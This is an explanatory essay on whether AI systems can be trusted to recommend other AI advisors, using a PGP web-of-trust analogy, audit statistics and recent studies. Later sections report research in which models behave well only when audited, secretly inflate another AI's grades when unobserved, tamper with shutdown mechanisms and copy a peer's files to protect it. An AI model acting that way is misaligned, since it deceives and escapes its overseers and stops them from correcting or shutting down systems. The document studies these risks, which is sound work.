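Maya could come to accept C's advice in several ways. A could recommend C directly. Maya could also authorise A to appoint recommenders, as a trust signature of depth 2 does for introducers, but A would then have to appoint B explicitly. Instead, she asks her accountant to look at recommendations that B has made to other clients. They seem reasonable, so Maya rates B as a marginal recommender. She gives the accountant the same rating. The accountant then makes her own enquiries and also recommends C. C now has two marginal recommenders,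 so Maya accepts its advice.

#### Four things that can go wrong

Each row below starts again from this point, with B and C both accepted.

| What Maya discovers | What she changes | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| B's service has been using a cheaper model | B's identity becomes unconfirmed | She stops using B's advice. C loses B's recommendation and is no longer accepted |
| The genuine B gives bad advice | She stops accepting B's advice on international tax | C stays accepted, since B's rating as a recommender is separate |
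| A chose B by repeating B's advertising | She lowers A's rating as a recommender | B loses its only support. C stays accepted |
| A's operator told it to favour B in return for a commission | She stops counting A's recommendations and reviews its advice | B loses its only support. She checks everything else she accepted on A's word |

The substituted model resembles Fran's stolen key. Maya has no reason to think less of the genuine B or of A's judgement, since A recommended a different system from the one that has been answering her. If she can show that B recommended C before the substitution began, she can keep counting that recommendation. But she may not be able to date the substitution, because a check that B passed in March doesn't show which model was answering her in April.

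Maya will probably see only a bad answer, not its cause. She should check B's identity first, because an answer from a substitute tells her nothing about B. If the answer did come from B, it is evidence against B's advice and weaker evidence against A's judgement, because good recommenders sometimes choose advisors who make mistakes. She would lower A's rating if A had ignored obvious warnings or if several of its choices had turned out badly.

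Distinguishing an incompetent recommendation from a dishonest one is harder. An incompetent recommender's mistakes should favour different parties, while a biased recommender's will tend to favour the same one. Detecting this pattern takes many comparisons, like those researchers use to measure recommendation bias. The remedies also differ, as they do for certifiers. Maya can tell a careless A to compare independent test results, but that won't help if A's operator has told it what to conclude.

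She doesn't have to decide whether A itself can be dishonest. The operator earns the commission, so she has reason to doubt the operator's other advisors too, including any that use different models. The same model might recommend advisors fairly for another operator that gives it different instructions. If A's choice was careless, the fault is more likely to be in the model, and using that model through another operator may not help.

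This is also the only case in the table where a bad recommendation gives Maya reason to doubt A's own advice. An operator willing to take money for a recommendation may also be willing to take money to influence A's answers, so Maya should check whether A's tax advice has steered her towards anyone's products.

### Where advisors differ from keys

Whether a key belongs to Alice is a question of fact, so if two careful introducers check the same key and reach different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake. But two careful recommenders can disagree about C without either being wrong, because one may value caution and the other low tax bills.

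This weakens the argument for counting recommenders. Suppose B recommends C because it finds large savings, and the accountant recommends C because it explains its reasoning clearly. Maya counts two marginal recommendations, but neither addresses whether C will keep her out of trouble with the tax office. By contrast, two certifications of Alice's key support the same statement. Recommendations would add up in that way only if each recommender stated the task and the standard they applied.

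A recommendation is also usually a comparison. Carol can certify Alice's key without considering any other key, but if A calls B the best choice, it is comparing B with every other advisor. That claim can become false when a better advisor appears, even if B hasn't changed.

Bob can also test a few of Carol's certifications before relying on the rest, because he doesn't need to know more than Alice does to compare Alice's fingerprint with the one on his screen. Maya turned to A because she couldn't judge B herself. She can try B on questions with known answers, but those may be easier than the ones she needs help with. If A has chosen badly, Maya may not find out until a tax inspection years later, and until then A's record as a recommender will show no mistakes.

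This is partly why each of Maya's entries covers only one kind of task, since she can infer little about an advisor's work on treaties from its good results on payroll. But with three advisors and ten kinds of task, she would need 63 entries, one for each advisor's identity and two more for each combination of advisor and task. PGP users need to enter only a single rating per person, and many don't do even that. Maya could reduce the number by using broader categories, but then an advisor could earn her trust on easy questions and keep it on hard ones.

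## Testing AI systems as recommenders of other AI systems

Maya rated A as a full recommender because her accountant had reviewed several of its recommendations and found them well reasoned. But a well-reasoned recommendation can still turn out badly, and several recommendations are a small sample. To justify the rating, Maya needs someone other than A to check how often the advisors A recommends give good advice.

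No published experiment appears to have had AI systems recommend advisors to a person and then had independent experts check how those advisors perform. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly test how models judge one another's answers or delegate parts of their own work.

### A test with two scores

For example, Maya's trade association might hire tax specialists to test two systems, A and D, on 100 questions about opening a branch abroad.

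1. The specialists decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as advice that would lead to a penalty.
2. A and D each answer every question themselves.
3. For each question, A and D also choose one advisor from a fixed list.
4. Every advisor on the list answers every question, whether or not anyone chose it.
5. The specialists mark all the answers without knowing which system wrote them or who chose it.

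| Correct answers out of 100 | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own answers | 60 | 88 |
| Answers from the advisors it chose | 85 | 72 |
| Expected result of choosing from the list at random | 70 | 70 |
| Result of always choosing the best advisor on the list | 90 | 90 |

Maya should take advice from D and recommendations of other AI systems from A. If the association averaged each system's two scores, D would score higher, 80 to A's 72.5, and she might use D for both.

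The fourth step matters because a recommender can look good by choosing from a good list. A's choices beat random ones by 15 points, but D's beat them by only 2. The specialists should also test A as customers receive it, with its operator's instructions in place. If Maya wanted A to appoint other recommenders, the specialists would also have to test the advisors that A's appointees choose.

### How many recommendations to audit

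Suppose the specialists audit n of A's recommendations and find no failures. If A's true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Audited recommendations, none of which failed | Upper limit on the failure rate |
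|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even after 30 clean audits, A could still fail almost one time in ten, because a recommender with a failure rate of 9.5 per cent would pass all 30 about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, Maya needs about 300 clean audits, or about 473 audits if one of them finds a failure.

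The cases must also be independent. If A recommended B to 30 similar customers, and B gave all of them good advice, the specialists have mostly tested one choice 30 times. They would need cases with different tasks and different candidates. They may have to start testing again when the operator updates A.

There is no agreed standard for converting these limits into grades of trust. Maya might require 30 clean audits for marginal trust and 300 for full trust. Two marginal recommenders with 30 audits each would then seem to give roughly the same assurance together as a single recommender with 300. If each fails 9.5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together about 0.9 per cent of the time (0.095 × 0.095 ≈ 0.009).

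That saving comes entirely from assuming that the two recommenders fail independently. Without that assumption, the specialists would have to check about 300 cases in which both made a recommendation, and find no joint failures, to show that the two fail together less than 1 per cent of the time.

#### Good behaviour only under audit

These limits do not apply to a system that behaves differently when nobody is checking. A's operator could have A recommend advisors fairly to test accounts but favour B with paying customers. The specialists could then audit 300 or even 3,000 of the test recommendations without learning anything about the ones customers receive.

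They can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of A's ordinary recommendations after A has made them, provided A could not predict which ones they would select. They will probably still miss rare failures. If A gives a biased recommendation to one customer in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one. A could give biased recommendations only to the customers worth most to its operator, like a certifier who lies only when somebody pays him.

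### Judging other models' answers

A recommender can assess an advisor by reading samples of its work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether language models give higher marks to models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate, since two models that are usually right will usually agree. They used

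similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two unrelated models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right will agree on about 65.3 per cent of them. Both will be right on 64 per cent, and both will choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 80 per cent, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Goel and colleagues calculated agreement from the probabilities that the models gave to each option, so their measure also accounts for the models' confidence.

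Nine models judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions. Each of the 39 answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the answers written in the models' own words right or wrong without an answer key.

One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent to the small Qwen's 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody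 knows how to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

#### Favouritism without a motive

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, describe how a model can misjudge other models without favouritism. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A model used this way marks wrong answers as correct when they match its own, and marks right answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong. It therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones.

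This illustration shows what could happen if A, which gets 80 out of 100 questions right, marked B and C in this way.

| Number of answers out of 100 | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 95 |
| Correct, and the same as A's | 65 | 77 |
| Wrong, and the same as A's | 9 | 1 |
| Accepted by A | 74 | 78 |

B is 25 points better than C, but A's marks put B only 4 points ahead. A would give itself 100. Maya asked A about B because B was supposed to be better than A at international tax, but a judge of this kind cannot detect when another system is better than itself.

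Other researchers have tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality of those answers justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. In a study of job applications, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), most models preferred their own writing to human writing, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference between their own writing and other models' writing.

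*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. The effect was no weaker without a marking guide, and it decreased slightly when the judges were told which model had written each answer. Deliberate self-promotion should have increased with that information, although training to avoid the appearance of bias might also explain the decrease.

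These results are better evidence of poor judgement than of dishonesty. When a model accepts a mistake in someone else's work that it would also make, it may be accurately reporting its own conclusion.

### Choosing a model for a task

Recommending an advisor is different from grading an answer. A recommender has to predict how another system will perform on a question that system has not yet answered, and it may have no information about systems released after its own training. But a recommender with good records of other systems' performance could choose well without being able to grade answers itself.

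*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of this skill. It gave 11 models from seven companies a set of long tasks and let each model pass subtasks to any of the others. A handoff counted as correct if it went to the model with the best success rate, on earlier tasks, at the skill the subtask seemed to need.

| Information about the other models | Number of choices | Choices that went to the best model |
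|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Makers' claims and public rankings, included in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two outside models, included in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured success rates, included in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured success rates, available only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

With ten other models to choose from, random choices would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The models did slightly better than that when given only names. They did no better than chance when given makers' claims and public rankings, the sort of evidence A would have used if it had repeated B's advertising. Measured records helped, but even in the best condition the models failed to choose the best model about 70 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues ran each condition only once, and one person compiled all the profiles based on public claims.

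Better choices did not improve results overall, perhaps because the models seldom passed work on (at most 0.41 times per task on average). Gao and colleagues estimate that giving every task to the model with the best record would have raised success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points. The differences in the table would not have been visible from the finished tasks alone, which is a reason to score the choice of advisor separately.

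The benefit also varied between models. On a set of general research questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 40.6 to 57.1 per cent when it could look up measured records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points lower when it had any kind of information about the other models.

Descriptions alone can also mislead a model that chooses which other model should answer a question. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, assembled teams of four models and had a language model send each question to the member whose description fitted it best. On a test of common misconceptions, a team of the four models with the best individual scores got 43.9 per cent right, while the best single model got 59.3 per cent by answering every question itself. Some other teams beat the best single model. To keep out malicious models, Cao and colleagues recommend checking candidates' quality, for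 example by having a recruiter model interview each one over several turns and score it.

#### Knowing when to ask someone else

A recommender should also recognise when another system would do better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to solve or delegate each of 490 mathematics problems. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right when tested on all 490. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut also found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their successes better than chance.

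An AI system can have accurate information about a partner and still choose badly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.1 could answer a question or pass it to a teammate who was right 40 per cent of the time. The model kept track of the teammate's record fairly well, but it sometimes invented its own record or made a choice that contradicted its stated reasoning. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents chose between competing businesses, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal.

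These are failures of competence. An agent that always accepts the first offer will recommend whichever advisor replies fastest, without intending to favour anyone.

#### Recommending an AI assistant

As part of a study of brand preferences, *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant, a question much like Maya's. Anthropic's models named Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92 per cent of their answers. Models from other companies named it in 15 per cent.

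The recommendation therefore depended heavily on who made the recommender. Parikh did not test which assistant would have served the user best, so his figures cannot show how many of the recommendations were bad. The figures also don't suggest a general policy of promoting the maker's products, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

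Gao and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern when models delegated subtasks to other models. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.65 times as often as random selection would have, though based on only 52 choices. Anthropic's models showed no preference for their own company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google models less often than chance. But random selection is a poor standard of fairness, because a model from the same company may have been the best choice.

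### Misreporting another model's performance

To show that a recommender is dishonest, an experiment needs evidence beyond a wrong or convenient answer, such as a report that contradicts the model's own working, or one that changes when the model believes nobody is watching. Incompetence alone would not explain that change.

Yujin Potter and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2026. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded other AI systems accurately when they thought humans were monitoring them, but altered the scores when they thought humans weren't. Nobody had told the models to protect the other systems.

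*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which a model scores 20 pieces of another AI agent's work. The researchers chose work bad enough to fail, and a failing score means that the agent will be shut down. The model also finds a record of how well the two have worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers then check whether the model gives the agent a passing score anyway. In another version, they compare how the model behaves when it has and hasn't been told that it is being observed.

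The replication covered five models and, in most scenarios, confirmed that protective behaviour, including tampering with the shutdown mechanism and copying the agent's files to safety, increased with the quality of the past relationship. The size of the effect was less certain, since the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Another language model scored many of the transcripts, which may have introduced errors.

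The replication also tested a version in which a human employee faced dismissal, instead of an AI agent facing shutdown. The four models tested showed no significant difference in protective behaviour towards the human employee and the AI agent. The results therefore don't suggest that AI systems are especially loyal to each other, and a model might inflate its report on a human adviser too.

Models don't all respond the same way to decisions about shutting down themselves or another system. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on such decisions and sorted their behaviour into three patterns: overriding the decision, refusing to take part and complying fully.

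This is the strongest evidence here that a model may misreport what it knows about another system. But the models were grading work under threat of a shutdown, and A faces no such threat when it tells Maya which tax advisor to use. If a good working relationship had the same effect without that threat, A might overstate the abilities of advisors it had often worked with. Researchers could test this by giving A identical performance records for two advisors but different histories of cooperation, and checking whether its recommendations changed.

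### When two or three AI recommenders agree

Maya's rule of two marginal recommenders, or GnuPG's default of three, is useful only if different recommenders seldom choose the same bad advisor.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake on exam questions. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one time in three for random wrong answers. In a larger dataset of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random wrong answers.

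To illustrate how the first result applies to recommendations, suppose two recommenders each choose from one good advisor and three bad ones, and each picks a bad one 20 per cent of the time.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the good advisor | 64% | 70% |
| Both choose badly | 4% | 10% |
| Share of those cases in which they choose the same bad advisor | 1/3 | 60% |
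| Both choose the same bad advisor | 1.3% | 6% |
| Chance that an advisor they agree on is bad | 2% | 8% |

Even when the recommenders share mistakes, their agreement lowers the risk of error below the 20 per cent risk of relying on a single one. But the remaining risk is about four times what Maya would calculate if she assumed their mistakes were independent.

#### Where shared mistakes come from

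Two advisors sold under different names may use the same underlying model. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by 6.6. In the other dataset, a shared developer raised it by only 2.2 points. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

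More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar ability from other developers. Maya will want the most capable recommenders, but agreement among them may add the least evidence.

Training can give models from different companies the same preferences. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One brand was real and nine were invented, and no model ever recommended an invented one. If models behave similarly when recommending advisors, three of them could all favour a well-known advisor over a new one that is just as good. Maya would then count their recommendations separately even though they all rest on the same reputation.

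Parikh found that models tended to converge on the same recommended brands, and traced part of the convergence to the stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better, often from another model's judgements. In one training process, GPT-4o had rated the answers, and this stage moved the trained model's choices 8 percentage points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, even though the training data contained almost no comparisons of brands. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 14 points, and Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that had rated the answers.

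Recommenders can also influence one another directly. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. If a second system reads A's recommendation before making its own, Maya may receive A's opinion twice.

#### Reducing the dependence

Maya can reply that she should choose recommenders built on different models, give them separate evidence and have people audit the results. Some evidence supports each measure, but it is uneven.

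Using different models helps. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer roughly 40 per cent of the time if they had different developers and architectures, compared with about 54 per cent if they shared both. But 40 per cent is about three times the rate for random answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that its remedies substantially reduced a model's preference for its own writing. One remedy was a majority vote with smaller models that were less able to recognise their own work.

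Choosing models only because they differ can give poor results, since a bad model may differ from good ones mainly in its mistakes. In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, teams of models revised a shared answer to school mathematics problems. The team with the most varied strengths and weaknesses got 12.2 per cent right, while the team with the least varied got 56.5 per cent. The more successful ways of choosing models were based on ability as well as difference.

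The DecisionBench results suggest that measured records are better evidence than makers' claims. None of these experiments tested whether two recommenders become more independent if each sees different records. Maya could ask each recommender what it relied on, and count two recommendations as one if both are based on the same published test.

Audits by people directly measure how much recommenders' failures depend on one another, if the auditors record which recommenders failed on each case and not just how often each one failed. These audits are expensive because joint failures should be rarer than individual ones, so estimating their rate takes many cases. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI judges, which compares each judge's marks for each model with known correct answers.

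A human recommender may also be more independent than another AI system. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. Maya's second marginal recommender for C was her accountant, who made her own enquiries. If the accountant had asked B which advisor to suggest, her recommendation would have added little to B's.
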